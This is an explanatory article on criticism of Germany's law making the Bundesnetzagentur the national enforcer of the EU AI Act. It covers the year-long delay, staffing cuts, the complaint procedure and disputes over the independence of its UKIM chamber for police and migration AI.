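# Criticism of the Bundesnetzagentur model for enforcing the EU AI Act in Germany

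## What the AI Act requires of Germany and what the German law sets up

The Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency) is Germany's regulator for energy, telecommunications, post and railways. Since 29 July 2026 it has also been the country's central authority for enforcing the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). It received this role under a German law, the KI-MIG, which names the authorities that enforce the AI Act in Germany and sets their tasks. While the government and parliament were working on the KI-MIG, civil society groups, industry associations, data protection authorities, academics, opposition parties and the federal states criticised the arrangement. They objected to the late start, the small staff and the division of work among many authorities, and doubted that the supervisors would be independent enough. Many of them welcomed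 the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur itself.

### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in all member states, so Germany did not have to copy its rules into national law. The German parliament's committee report *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (Bundestag, 2026) describes the Act's purpose as a single market for AI products and services together with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The rules are stricter for riskier uses of AI.

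Article 5 bans some practices outright. One of the newest bans, added by an amendment of July 2026, covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

High-risk systems are legal but subject to strict duties. The maker of software that ranks job applicants, for example, has to test it, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it. The same amendment postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Some other systems have to meet only transparency rules.

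The AI Act works much like product safety law, which needs inspectors, and the EU leaves most of the inspection to the member states. Each has to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems on the market comply with the law and can order changes, withdrawals or fines. Each also needs at least one notifying authority, which approves the testing bodies that certify some high-risk systems. Until a country has named these authorities, even a ban that is already in force has little effect there. Pia Sombetzki (2026) made this point about Germany in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, noting that the first bans had applied since February 2025 but no authority existed there to take a citizen's complaint.

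### What Article 70 demands of the authorities

Article 70 sets the standard that national authorities must meet, and most of the German dispute concerns its wording. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 70* page requires the authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members to refrain from anything incompatible with their duties.

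The article also requires member states to give the authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources" and the infrastructure to do their work effectively. The authorities must have "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available", with expertise in AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Each government must reassess its authorities' needs every year and report to the Commission on their money and staff every two years.

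Article 70's requirements are demanding but leave much open. The article sets no minimum headcount or budget and has no express rule on whether a minister may give the authority instructions. It lets each country decide how many authorities to have, "in accordance with the organisational needs of the Member State". Germany could have chosen a single body or several dozen, provided that each met the standard.

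### The four roles of the Bundesnetzagentur

Germany chose to enforce the AI Act through one central agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, alongside many other agencies. The rules in force are in the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt). They differ in places from earlier drafts.

Under §2 of the German law, the Bundesnetzagentur is the market surveillance authority wherever the law does not name another body. Large exceptions go to bodies including the financial supervisor BaFin, the existing product safety authorities, and state authorities for AI that the states' own public bodies use. In a press release on the day the law took effect, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) listed its remaining areas as AI in radio equipment and certain systems used in worker management, critical infrastructure and education.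 In its own areas it also enforces the AI Act's bans and transparency rules. A separate three-member chamber inside the agency, the UKIM, is responsible for high-risk AI in policing, migration, justice and elections, unless a state body runs the system.

The Bundesnetzagentur is also Germany's single point of contact. It forwards messages from the EU's AI Office, authorities in other member states and members of the public to the responsible German body. The other German authorities send most of their mandatory reports to Brussels through the agency, using its electronic forms. The agency must publish these authorities' contact addresses on its website. Its coordination centre, the KoKIVO, advises them but cannot bind them.

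As central complaints office, the Bundesnetzagentur accepts complaints about any breach of the AI Act, including those that another authority will have to decide.

Its fourth role is to run a regulatory sandbox (*KI-Reallabor*), where companies can develop, train and test a new AI system under supervision and learn which legal requirements apply before they put it on the market. Under §13 the agency must operate at least one. The AI Act gives small firms and start-ups priority access, and the German law extends that priority to research institutions, universities and their spin-offs. If a test involves personal data, the responsible data protection authority judges whether the special rules for sandboxes allow it.

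The law also gives the agency a good deal of advisory work around the sandbox, so the agency can both fine companies and help them get their products to market. An online service desk already offers companies a tool for a first estimate of their system's risk level. Public bodies can ask the agency whether a particular program counts as AI, or as high-risk, but only after their ministry has signed an agreement to cover the cost and the staff positions. Klaus Müller, the agency's president, described the agency in the press release as "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem".

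### The path of a complaint

Suppose a woman in Cologne discovers that a German company's app turns ordinary photographs of her into nude images. She believes the app breaks the new ban.

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, even if the breach does not affect them. The agency has to run a complaints system that is easy to reach, accessible to people with disabilities and user-friendly. The complaint form must let affected people submit complaints that are precise and well reasoned enough to act on.

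The Bundesnetzagentur then works out which authority is responsible. It handles this complaint itself because the app belongs to a private company. It would have forwarded a complaint about a bank's credit scoring to BaFin, and one about software in a city office to the authority that her state has named. When the agency forwards a complaint, it must tell the person who complained which authority now has it. If the matter also concerns a body that protects fundamental rights, that body receives the complaint too. Other authorities send the Bundesnetzagentur a copy of any complaint they receive within their own remit, which should give the agency an overview of complaints across the country.

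Article 85 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints on its page *Article 85*, requires authorities to ensure that complaints are "taken into account for the purpose of conducting market surveillance activities". This is weaker than a right to an investigation, and §8 of the KI-MIG sets no deadline for answering the complainant.

If the agency does investigate, it has strong powers, most of which come from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. Inspectors can enter business premises during normal working hours, and at other times only to avert urgent dangers. They can also examine a system remotely through its programming interface and bring in outside technicians. In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf KI-MIG*, Marvin Pawelczyk (2026) of the digital industry association Bitkom warned that remote access could disrupt live services and that the bill contained no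 vetting or qualification rules for outsiders who might see trade secrets. §11 of the adopted law still contains no such rules.

If the suspicion proves right, the agency can order the company to change the app or take it off the market. The company can object and go to court. Under the KI-MIG, an appeal does not suspend BaFin's orders or orders on certain radio and medical products, but the law has no such rule for an app like this one.

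The agency can also fine a company up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, figures also given in Compliance Kit's practitioners' guide, *Market Surveillance (EU AI Act)*. If the company contests the fine and the case reaches the public prosecutor, the prosecutor can drop it only with the agency's consent. The KI-MIG sets separate fines of up to 50,000 euros for lesser breaches, such as an employer that uses high-risk software refusing to give a rejected applicant the explanation the AI Act entitles her to.

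Section 17 rules out fines against public bodies. The authority can still issue orders to them, but it first has to inform the office that oversees the public body and, except in urgent cases, give that office a chance to comment. A citizen's complaint about a government department can therefore lead to a correction at most.

### The critics and the hearing of March 2026

The criticism came from groups that usually want different things from a regulator. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch, for which Sombetzki wrote, examines how automated decisions affect people and wants data protection authorities to supervise the state's most sensitive uses of AI. Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies and fears sixteen different state regimes, overlapping investigations and a stricter reading of the AI Act than elsewhere in Europe. The national consumer federation, Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv),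 asked for more attention to consumers in *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2026), which deals with the complaints office and the right to an explanation. The KI Bundesverband, the association of German AI companies, saw the right impulses in the draft but wanted less bureaucracy, as it wrote in *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

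Public authorities were also among the critics. They included the Datenschutzkonferenz, the forum in which the federal and state data protection supervisors agree on common positions, and the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the state governments vote. The Bundesrat adopted its opinion on 27 March 2026, published in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). Its first request was that the Bundesnetzagentur also supervise AI in products that the bill left to the existing product safety authorities.

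Jonas Botta of the German Research Institute for Public Administration advised parliament on the bill. The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* reviewed an earlier draft section by section.

Many of these critics met on 23 March 2026 at a public hearing on the government's bill, held by the Bundestag's committee for digital affairs and state modernisation. The committee had invited ten people. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026) gives their names and who proposed them.

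| Witness | Organisation | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Miika Blinn | vzbv | SPD |
| Lajla Fetic | appliedAI Institute for Europe | SPD |
| Patrick Glauner | Deggendorf Institute of Technology | CDU/CSU |
| Robert Kilian | KI Bundesverband | CDU/CSU |
| Marvin Pawelczyk | Bitkom | CDU/CSU |
| Jonas Botta | German Research Institute for Public Administration | Greens |
| Pia Sombetzki | AlgorithmWatch | Die Linke |
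| Klaus Müller | Bundesnetzagentur | the committee |
| Claudia Plattner | Federal Office for Information Security | the committee |
| Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider | Federal data protection commissioner | the committee |

The governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, had proposed five of the seven witnesses nominated by parties, and the bill drew criticism even from among those five. The committee had also invited Müller to the same hearing as the data protection commissioner, whose office was the main alternative to his agency for the sensitive cases.

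### What the critics welcomed

AlgorithmWatch and the industry associations both welcomed the bill's creation of a central, coordinating contact point at the Bundesnetzagentur. AlgorithmWatch's Sombetzki acknowledged the agency's experience in coordinating other authorities. She also wanted it to run a public register of the AI systems that federal authorities use, a task for which she considered it ideally suited. The law does not provide for such a register. She did not, however, support the agency's supervision of police, border and court systems.

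The KI Bundesverband listed the central contact point first among the positive features, because companies, especially start-ups and smaller firms, would for the first time know whom to ask. Pawelczyk found the division between the Bundesnetzagentur and the specialised authorities complex, but pragmatic and welcome given the EU's deadlines and Germany's federal structure. In its *Position zur nationalen Durchführung der KI-Verordnung (KI-VO)* (2026), the digital economy association BVDW was pleased that the government's draft settled the responsibilities. When the Bundestag was about to pass the law in June, Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) called it good news for every company that develops or uses AI.

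Some of this praise reflects relief that someone was finally in charge. Those who praise the use of existing authorities also want different contacts. ZVEI, the electrical industry association, welcomed an earlier draft in *Nationale Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2025) because it involved the sector authorities that already supervise its members' products, so those firms would keep their current contact. A software start-up that has no such authority wants the Bundesnetzagentur as its contact, and a company that sells both machines and software may have two contacts.

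## The late start and the number of staff

Until 29 July 2026, neither kind of company could turn to a German authority with powers under the AI Act. The EU had given member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, a deadline the federal government repeated in its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Germany missed it by 361 days. The first bans had applied since 2 February 2025, so nobody in Germany could enforce them for 542 days.

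### How the law came to be a year late

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | EU deadline for naming national authorities |
| 11 September 2025 | The digital ministry presents its draft |
| 13 February 2026 | The government, after a cabinet decision, sends the bill to the Bundesrat as especially urgent |
| 9 March 2026 | The government sends the bill to the Bundestag |
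| 11 June 2026 | The Bundestag passes the law |
| 10 July 2026 | The law clears the Bundesrat |
| 29 July 2026 | The law takes effect |

The bans took effect in February 2025, but the EU did not require member states to have authorities until August 2025. No government was late during that period, so Germany is not at fault for six of the 18 months.

The change of government probably explains part of the remaining year. Germany held an early election in February 2025, and on 6 May the new chancellor gave responsibility for digital policy to a new ministry. That ministry was still building up its staff in February 2026, according to the Bundesregierung's *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (2026), a written answer to questions from the AfD, the far-right opposition party. But it had an earlier ministry draft to work from. The Universität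 des Saarlandes noted that the press had reported on this draft in January 2025, and the draft already estimated how many new staff the Bundesnetzagentur would need.

Most of the delay came before the bill reached the Bundestag, which received it seven months after the EU's deadline and passed it three months later. In October 2025 the Greens had called on the government to act, and they found it incomprehensible that the bill came only in March 2026.

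The government also used the EU's deadline as an argument for its model. It had considered a single authority for all AI systems, possibly based on a treaty with the states. Six months after the deadline had passed, it told the AfD that it had rejected the idea mainly because the process could not have been finished in time.

### Bans without an enforcer

AlgorithmWatch's main objection to the delay was that nobody could take a citizen's complaint. In Austria, which was even later than Germany, the human rights group SOS Mitmensch wanted to complain in early October 2026 about deepfakes that lacked the label the AI Act requires. Austria's AI service desk replied that the country had no complaints office. On 19 November the group was still calling on the government to set one up (SOS Mitmensch, *Wo bleibt die KI-Beschwerdestelle, Herr Staatssekretär Pröll?*, 2026). Before 29 July, someone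 in Germany who wanted to report a banned system would have been in much the same position.

The chambers of commerce complained that firms lacked official contacts for their questions about the AI Act. The Bundesnetzagentur partly filled this gap with its AI service desk, which it opened in July 2025, a year before it had any legal powers. The Bundesregierung told the AfD that the desk's web pages had drawn 50,556 views by 26 January 2026, but that only about 90 people or organisations had sent an enquiry.

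Fifty of those enquiries came from companies and five from public authorities. Sixteen of the 55 were general questions about the AI Act, eleven concerned the duty to train staff in the use of AI, and five were about high-risk systems. The government's breakdown has no category for the bans, and none of the enquiries was a complaint. The desk was a small advice service that could tell a company what the law required but could not order anyone to stop breaking it.

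People harmed by a banned system could in principle go to court without waiting for an authority. The European Commission took the view in its February 2025 guidelines that the bans had direct effect, so affected people could rely on them in national courts and ask for an interim injunction. In practice this is a poor substitute for a regulator, because a claimant has to know that a company is using the system, find evidence of how it works without an inspector's powers, and risk paying the other side's costs. Data protection authorities could also act during the gap if a banned practice involved personal data, but only under data protection law.

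### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU made part of the delay less harmful by postponing its own rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 amendment that also added the ban on AI-generated intimate images. The Commission's 2025 proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards, according to the Munich chamber of commerce (IHK München, 2025). The adopted version sets fixed dates instead, the first in December 2027.

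Without this change, the Bundesnetzagentur would have become responsible for high-risk systems four days after receiving its powers. It now has 16 months to prepare. The postponement did not affect the bans already in force, which AlgorithmWatch's objection was about. The duty to label deepfakes also began in August 2026.

In June 2026 the German parliament adapted the KI-MIG to the omnibus, although the EU had not yet formally adopted the omnibus. The Council, in which the member states' governments sit, had approved the text in principle, and the Bundestag's digital committee expected the procedure to end before 2 August. The largest adjustment concerned AI in machines, which the omnibus moves out of the part of the AI Act that applies in full to products. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write AI requirements into the separate EU regulation on machines. The committee ensured that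 the authorities that inspect machines can still get help from the coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur.

The omnibus also gave the governing parties a reason to reject a Green motion from autumn 2025, which had asked for faster implementation and for enough posts at the Bundesnetzagentur, to be filled promptly once the law took effect. The digital committee rejected the motion on 10 June 2026 with the votes of CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD, while Die Linke abstained. According to the Bundestag's report on the motion, the SPD argued that the government's bill already met the motion's central aims and that developments at EU level had made the motion obsolete. This response addresses the demand for speed but not the demand for staff.

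### From 99.7 posts to 45

The ministry's draft of August 2025 provided 99.7 posts for the Bundesnetzagentur's new tasks, at a yearly staff cost of 9.79 million euros. By Sombetzki's count, the 2026 bill reduced the posts by two thirds, to 33.2, and the funding by 62 percent, to 3.678 million euros. The average cost of a post rose from about 98,000 to about 111,000 euros, which suggests that the cut fell more heavily on junior posts. Of the 33.2 posts, 23 are in the highest career grade of the German civil service, which normally requires a master's degree.

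The associations had little chance to object at the drafting stage because the version the ministry sent them for comment in autumn 2025 contained no breakdown of the planned resources.

The AfD attacked the same staffing plan as too large, calling the new structure a bureaucratic monster with 43 new posts at the Bundesnetzagentur and 49 million euros of extra cost a year. Both figures come from the bill and are consistent with AlgorithmWatch's. The 43 posts consist of the 33.2 for specialist work under the AI Act and another 9.8 for internal services that the specialists need. The 49 million euros are the yearly cost for all German authorities together, and two thirds of it falls on the states and municipalities.

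These figures were already out of date on the day the AfD cited them. In the budget committee's report, *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses*, Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues (2026) recalculated the costs after parliament's changes to the bill.

| | Government bill | After parliament's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist posts at the Bundesnetzagentur | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Posts for internal services | 9.8 | 9.8 |
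| All posts at the Bundesnetzagentur | 43.0 | 45.0 |
| Yearly cost of the specialist staff | €3.678 million | €3.889 million |
| Yearly running costs for IT, sandbox and EU database link | €6.3 million | €6.5 million |
| One-off costs at the Bundesnetzagentur | €3 million | €7 million |
| Yearly cost for all German authorities | €48.997 million | €49.370 million |

With overheads, the agency's AI work should cost about 13.1 million euros a year. Half of this goes to computer systems, the sandbox and the link to the EU's database of high-risk systems.

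The two posts that parliament added came with additional work and were not a concession to the critics. Parliament had given the agency a register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, the supervision of AI used by insurance brokers and investment intermediaries, and a more active role in coordinating the other authorities, so the ratio of staff to tasks hardly changed.

The Federal Office for Information Security is to receive 13 posts for its tasks under the law, the security services' technology centre ZITiS eight and the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health five. Even if all 26 posts were used for work once meant for the Bundesnetzagentur, they would replace only about 40 percent of the 66.5 posts cut between the August draft and the bill.

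It is harder to judge whether 45 posts are too few than either side suggests, because Article 70 sets no number and nobody yet knows how many complaints and inspections to expect. The Bundesnetzagentur employed the equivalent of 3,033 full-time staff on 1 January 2026, so the AI posts would add about 1.5 percent. But the new staff have to cover policing, migration and court systems as well as job software and deepfakes, and must also advise companies and other authorities. The critics' best evidence is an estimate by the ministry's own officials, who half a year earlier had put the need at three times the specialist staff in the bill.

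### The government's reasoning and the 2027 budget

The government defended its calculation as provisional. Its bill tied the staffing figures to a later evaluation of the new structure, after which the government could adjust capacity to need. When the AfD asked whether a smaller overall budget would weaken the agency's digital supervision, the government replied that the agency would continue to work effectively through clear priorities, better processes and the use of AI.

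Starting small and growing later would be reasonable while most high-risk duties are not yet in force, but the first evaluation may come too late to add staff before they apply. The law requires that evaluation within 18 months, by the end of January 2028. If the government takes that long, the high-risk duties will already have applied for nearly two months, and any additional posts would still have to be budgeted for and filled.

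The Bundesnetzagentur may also not get all 45 posts, because the figure in the law's cost estimate is a calculation of need, and the actual number depends on each year's budget. In August 2026, less than a month after the KI-MIG took effect, Moraht (2026) reported in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* that the government planned no further posts for the part of the agency that handles digital services and platforms. That part had just taken on the AI Act and the Data Act, an EU law on access to data, in addition to the Digital Services Act, the EU's rules for online platforms. Moraht described the gap between the calculated need and the planned staff as huge.

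That same month, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwei Prozent Stelleneinsparung geplant* (2026) reported that the government's draft budget for 2027 included a two percent cut in posts across the federal administration.

In November the Bundestag's budget committee approved 1.52 billion euros for the digital ministry for 2027, 72.04 million more than the government had proposed, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Digitaletat steigt deutlich an* (2026). The ministry's budget has to cover the Bundesnetzagentur's extra AI costs. These figures cover the whole ministry, so they do not show how many AI supervisors the agency can hire. But the agency's 13.1 million euros would be less than one percent of the ministry's budget, so the government could afford many more supervisors.

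The government said the equivalent of 34.18 full-time staff were already working on supervision under the Digital Services Act and the AI Act together on 1 January 2026. Nearly all of them must have worked on the Digital Services Act, because the agency had no tasks under the AI Act yet. The government could not yet tell the AfD which employees would take on those tasks or what qualifications they would have.

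### Who can complain, and how precisely

Staffing matters most to people who want to complain, because staff have to read their complaints. Parliament did respond to criticism on this point. An earlier draft had included a promise of easy access to the complaints system. The bill kept this promise only in its explanatory notes, while §8 itself referred only to the federal rules on accessible information technology, which help people with disabilities but don't govern how simple the procedure has to be.

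The Bundestag's digital committee put the promise of easy access back into the law. It wanted this to apply to all communication between the Bundesnetzagentur and the complainant, including when the agency passes a complaint to another authority. The clarification is useful because the agency will pass on many complaints.

In the same sentence of the law, however, the committee added that the system must make precise and well-reasoned complaints possible. This can be read as a service to the public, with a form whose questions help a layperson describe the case, or as a filter that lets an overworked agency set vague complaints aside. The wording favours the first reading, because it places the duty on the system rather than on the person complaining. The committee's notes also support that reading, since they mention low-threshold access for consumers.

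The risk of the stricter reading remains, because people affected by AI often know very little about it. A rejected job applicant may not know which software ranked her, or whether any did, so she can hardly give precise reasons for suspecting it. Sombetzki wanted the public register of government AI partly to give people a basis for questions and complaints. The only register parliament added is for critical infrastructure, and it is closed to the public.

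The Greens wanted to go further in a second proposal to the committee in June 2026. They asked for binding deadlines for handling complaints and a way for complainants to check the status of their case at any time. The agency would also have had to analyse all complaints for patterns and publish the results regularly. This could make even imprecise complaints useful, since an inspector may learn more from twenty vague reports about the same program than from a single well-argued one. CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted the proposal down, while the Greens and Die Linke voted for it.

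### Enforcement since July 2026

As of early December 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur is not known to have imposed a fine or published a decision under the AI Act. Four months is a short time for a new authority, and most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The ban on AI-generated intimate images, which is likely to prompt complaints from ordinary people, took effect only on 2 December.

The agency's record with online platforms gives some idea of how quickly it will enforce the AI Act. It became Germany's main supervisor under the Digital Services Act in 2024 and received 884 reports through its complaints portal that year. The Bundesregierung told the AfD that, by February 2026, the agency had imposed no sanctions on providers based or legally represented in Germany. This suggests that companies are unlikely to face many AI fines soon, but it is weak evidence of inactivity, because a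 regulator can also achieve a good deal by warning companies or negotiating changes.

For now, companies may have more to do with the data protection authorities than with the Bundesnetzagentur. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, a consultancy's article written some months after the law took effect, advised companies that the data protection authorities usually matter more to their use of AI.

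## Whether the supervision is independent enough

The critics also wanted the data protection authorities to supervise AI in policing, migration, justice and elections. The AI Act names them first for this work, but Germany gave the federal part to a chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur. The main legal dispute about the KI-MIG became whether that chamber is independent enough.

### A general standard and a stricter one

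The debate often mixes up two rules. Article 70 requires every authority that enforces the AI Act to act independently and impartially. Article 74(8) is stricter but covers only high-risk systems in policing, migration and border control, the courts and elections, including biometric systems in those fields. For these systems, a member state must designate either a data protection authority or another authority under the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680.

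That directive governs how police and prosecutors handle personal data, and the four articles describe the bodies that supervise them. Each supervisory body must act with complete independence and have its own staff, enough resources and a separate, public annual budget. Its members need suitable qualifications, particularly in data protection, and may not seek or take instructions or hold incompatible jobs. Parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body appoints them for at least four years through a transparent procedure. They can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the office.

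Outside these sensitive fields, the agency has less protection. The government's bill refers to a part of the Bundesnetzagentur under the digital ministry's *Fachaufsicht*, a form of supervision that normally lets a ministry give instructions on the substance of a decision. The KI-MIG forbids instructions only to the chamber. If a minister wanted to influence a case about recruitment software, the agency would have to rely on the general wording of Article 70.

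The Weizenbaum Institute approved of giving AI supervision to an existing independent agency. The Bundesnetzagentur's long experience with powerful energy and telecoms companies supports that view when the AI belongs to a company. That experience is weaker evidence that the agency could supervise the police independently, because the pressure would then come from the government.

### The chamber and its three members

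The UKIM chamber consists of the Bundesnetzagentur's president, who chairs it, and the two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority. The chair's vote breaks a tie, which can only happen if a member is absent or abstains. Under §4, the chamber acts completely independently, is free of direct and indirect outside influence, and neither seeks nor accepts instructions. This wording follows the directive closely. The chamber can also open investigations on its own initiative.

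The agency's advisory council, made up of members of the Bundestag and representatives of the Bundesrat, proposes candidates for all three posts. The federal government makes the final decision and can choose someone else, and the Federal President then formally appoints the person chosen.

The government considered making the whole agency independent or creating an independent department within it, but chose a chamber modelled on the ruling chambers that already decide other cases at the agency. The bill's explanatory notes call this the most suitable solution after weighing the legal requirements against practical feasibility. This justification is odd because complete independence is a legal minimum, which a government cannot reduce for practical reasons.

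The law also limits what the chamber can examine. When the police use remote biometric identification, such as searching camera footage for a suspect's face, the chamber does not review whether that use was lawful. According to the notes, the courts can already do so, and the chamber checks only whether the police documented the search.

In urgent cases, an authority may act against a public body without first hearing the office that oversees it, but this exception does not apply to law enforcement. The office that supervises a federal police force therefore always gets advance notice and some time to respond, though it cannot veto the chamber's decisions.

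### The comparison with the data protection commissioner

AlgorithmWatch's main argument was that the data protection authorities were far more independent than the UKIM. Sombetzki gave the federal commissioner as her example. The table compares the commissioner and the UKIM against the directive's main conditions.

| Condition in the directive | UKIM | Federal data protection commissioner |
|---|---|---|
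| Transparent appointment by parliament, government, head of state or an independent body | The government chooses, the Federal President appoints | The Bundestag elects the commissioner |
| No instructions or outside influence | §4 forbids both | Bound only by the law |
| Qualifications, particularly in data protection | The KI-MIG sets none | The law requires expertise in data protection |
| Own staff, directed only by the members | Staff of the agency, who answer only to the chamber while working for it | Staff of a separate federal authority |
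| Separate, public annual budget | The KI-MIG provides none | Own section of the federal budget |

The commissioner is clearly more independent, but Article 74(8) does not require Germany to pick the most independent body. The directive expressly allows a government to appoint the members, so the government's power to make the final decision on appointments is not a breach. That power still matters in practice, because a president who hopes for a second term depends on the government whose police and border systems the chamber supervises.

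The chamber's lack of a separate budget is a more serious problem. The bill's cost table combines the chamber and the agency's ordinary AI market surveillance in a single item of 5.8 million euros a year, and the extra money for the agency comes from the digital ministry's budget. The government may not give the chamber instructions, but it can still leave it short of staff. The Bundestag could easily fix this by giving the chamber its own budget line, because the directive allows the separate budget to be part of the national one.

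It is less clear whether the chamber's staff are independent enough. The directive requires a supervisory body to choose and have its own staff. The chamber has its own office and can draw on the agency's staff, whom its chair already leads as the agency's president. While doing the chamber's work, they answer to nobody else. But the same inspector may spend the rest of the week in a part of the agency that the ministry supervises, and may want a career there.

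AlgorithmWatch also doubted the members' expertise. The three divide the agency's subjects among themselves, and one vice-president is responsible only for energy, so Sombetzki questioned whether all three could judge a police or asylum system equally well. She pointed out that the German law on digital services requires the head of the unit that supervises online platforms to have experience with digital business models and know the relevant law. The KI-MIG has no such rule. In its notes, the government instead justifies the chamber's membership by arguing that the rights at stake are so important that the members should be as senior as possible.

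Seniority may help the chamber stand up to a ministry, but it does not replace knowledge of data protection, which the directive requires of the members themselves. The agency has to involve the data protection authorities where a case touches their remit, and the bill gives the federal commissioner 4.6 posts for this cooperation. She can contribute her office's expertise but has no vote in the chamber.

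### One leadership for agency and chamber

Die Linke, the left-wing opposition party, argued that the chamber probably does not meet the AI Act's requirements for independence because the same people run both the chamber and the agency. According to the Bundestag's committee report, the party welcomed the supervisory structure as long overdue but abstained on the law for this reason.

The government responds in the notes to its bill, where it reads "authority" in Article 74(8) broadly enough to include a unit inside an existing agency. In its view, placing the unit there does no harm as long as nobody can instruct or supervise it.

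The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted "complete independence" strictly. In 2010 it ruled against Germany because state governments supervised the authorities that monitored how companies handled personal data. The court held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to compromise the authorities' independence. In 2012 it ruled against Austria, whose data protection commission was closely tied to the Federal Chancellery. The commission's managing member was a federal official supervised by a superior, and its office staff belonged to the Chancellery. Both cases concerned an older directive that used the same phrase.

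The UKIM is better protected than the Austrian commission was, because its members have no superior when they sit in the chamber and the Bundesnetzagentur is not a ministry. But the agency's president also chairs the chamber. He runs a department that takes instructions from the digital ministry and depends on it for funding, yet as chair he may have to order a federal authority to switch off a system that the same government wants. Die Linke's objection is therefore stronger than the complaint about appointments, though no court has yet ruled on a chamber of this kind.

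### Whether Germany had to choose the data protection authorities

The federal and state data protection authorities argued in the DSK's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) that the September 2025 draft law should have given them the task of supervision.

The DSK, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, read Article 74(8) narrowly, taking "any other authority" to cover only countries where a separate independent body already supervises how the police handle data. It relied on recital 159 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that mentions powers the market surveillance authorities received under Directive 2016/680. The DSK took this to mean authorities that already had those powers, which the new chamber did not. It added that EU lawmakers had agreed to exceptions from the ban on live facial recognition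 by the police only on condition that suitable supervision was in place.

The wording allows this reading but does not require it. Article 74(8) refers to the conditions that another authority must meet, but does not state that this authority must already exist. The recital's next sentence mentions national data protection authorities separately, which suggests that the market surveillance authority may be a different body. Recitals also cannot override the articles they explain. The government was probably free to choose any body that met the conditions.

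Critics also have a stronger, practical argument. The data protection authorities still supervise the police's use of personal data, so a federal police force using high-risk AI now has two supervisors for the same system. The government, however, argued that if the data protection authorities took over the sensitive fields, companies and public bodies would face unclear responsibilities, different authorities might interpret the AI Act differently, and they would compete for scarce AI specialists. It added that data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation.

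The point about experience is fair, since the AI Act works largely like product safety law. The argument for uniformity became much weaker when the final law left supervision of AI used by the states' own public bodies to authorities that each state names. The DSK had objected that a federal agency could not constitutionally supervise state police and schools, and the government's bill dropped that part of the draft. The states run most of Germany's policing, so the chamber will not supervise most police AI. The states must also comply with Article 74(8), and any of them can name its data protection authority as the supervisor.

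### The infringement warning and a three-sentence reply

In March 2026 the Bundesrat warned that the chamber might lead to infringement proceedings, in which the European Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice. According to the opinion published by the Bundestag, the states asked the government to examine whether it could set up the chamber with the data protection authorities' involvement and in line with Articles 41 to 44. This would have been a compromise between the government's model and the DSK's.

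The Bundesrat gave little reasoning. It considered the conditions unmet because the chamber's members come from the Bundesnetzagentur, but it did not say which condition this violated. The government gave even less reasoning. Its three-sentence reply stated that it had already examined the question thoroughly, that its solution did not violate EU law, and that the chamber was completely independent and met Articles 41 to 44.

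The bill's notes give slightly more detail, citing the ban on instructions, the appointment by the head of state, and the agency's statute, which regulates terms of office, reappointment and incompatible posts. They do not explain how the chamber meets the conditions on a separate budget or on data protection qualifications. They also cite the wrong provision for complete independence, Article 41(2) of the directive instead of Article 42. The government may have a fuller legal analysis, but it did not publish one with the bill or the reply.

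The Bundestag adopted changes to the bill on 11 June 2026 but passed §4, and with it the chamber, as drafted. The digital committee rejected a Green motion that would have placed the chamber in an independent unit like the one for digital services. The motion also asked the government to examine whether a single body at arm's length from the state could supervise all the EU's digital laws. The Greens complained that the coalition's changes hardly took up the experts' advice and that truly independent oversight was still missing.

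The government still has time to change the chamber before its main work begins, because the duties for high-risk AI in law enforcement start only in December 2027. If it leaves the chamber unchanged, the Commission could challenge the arrangement. A company that receives an order from the chamber could also ask a court to overturn the order on the ground that Germany had designated the wrong authority.

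### The Finance Ministry's agreement

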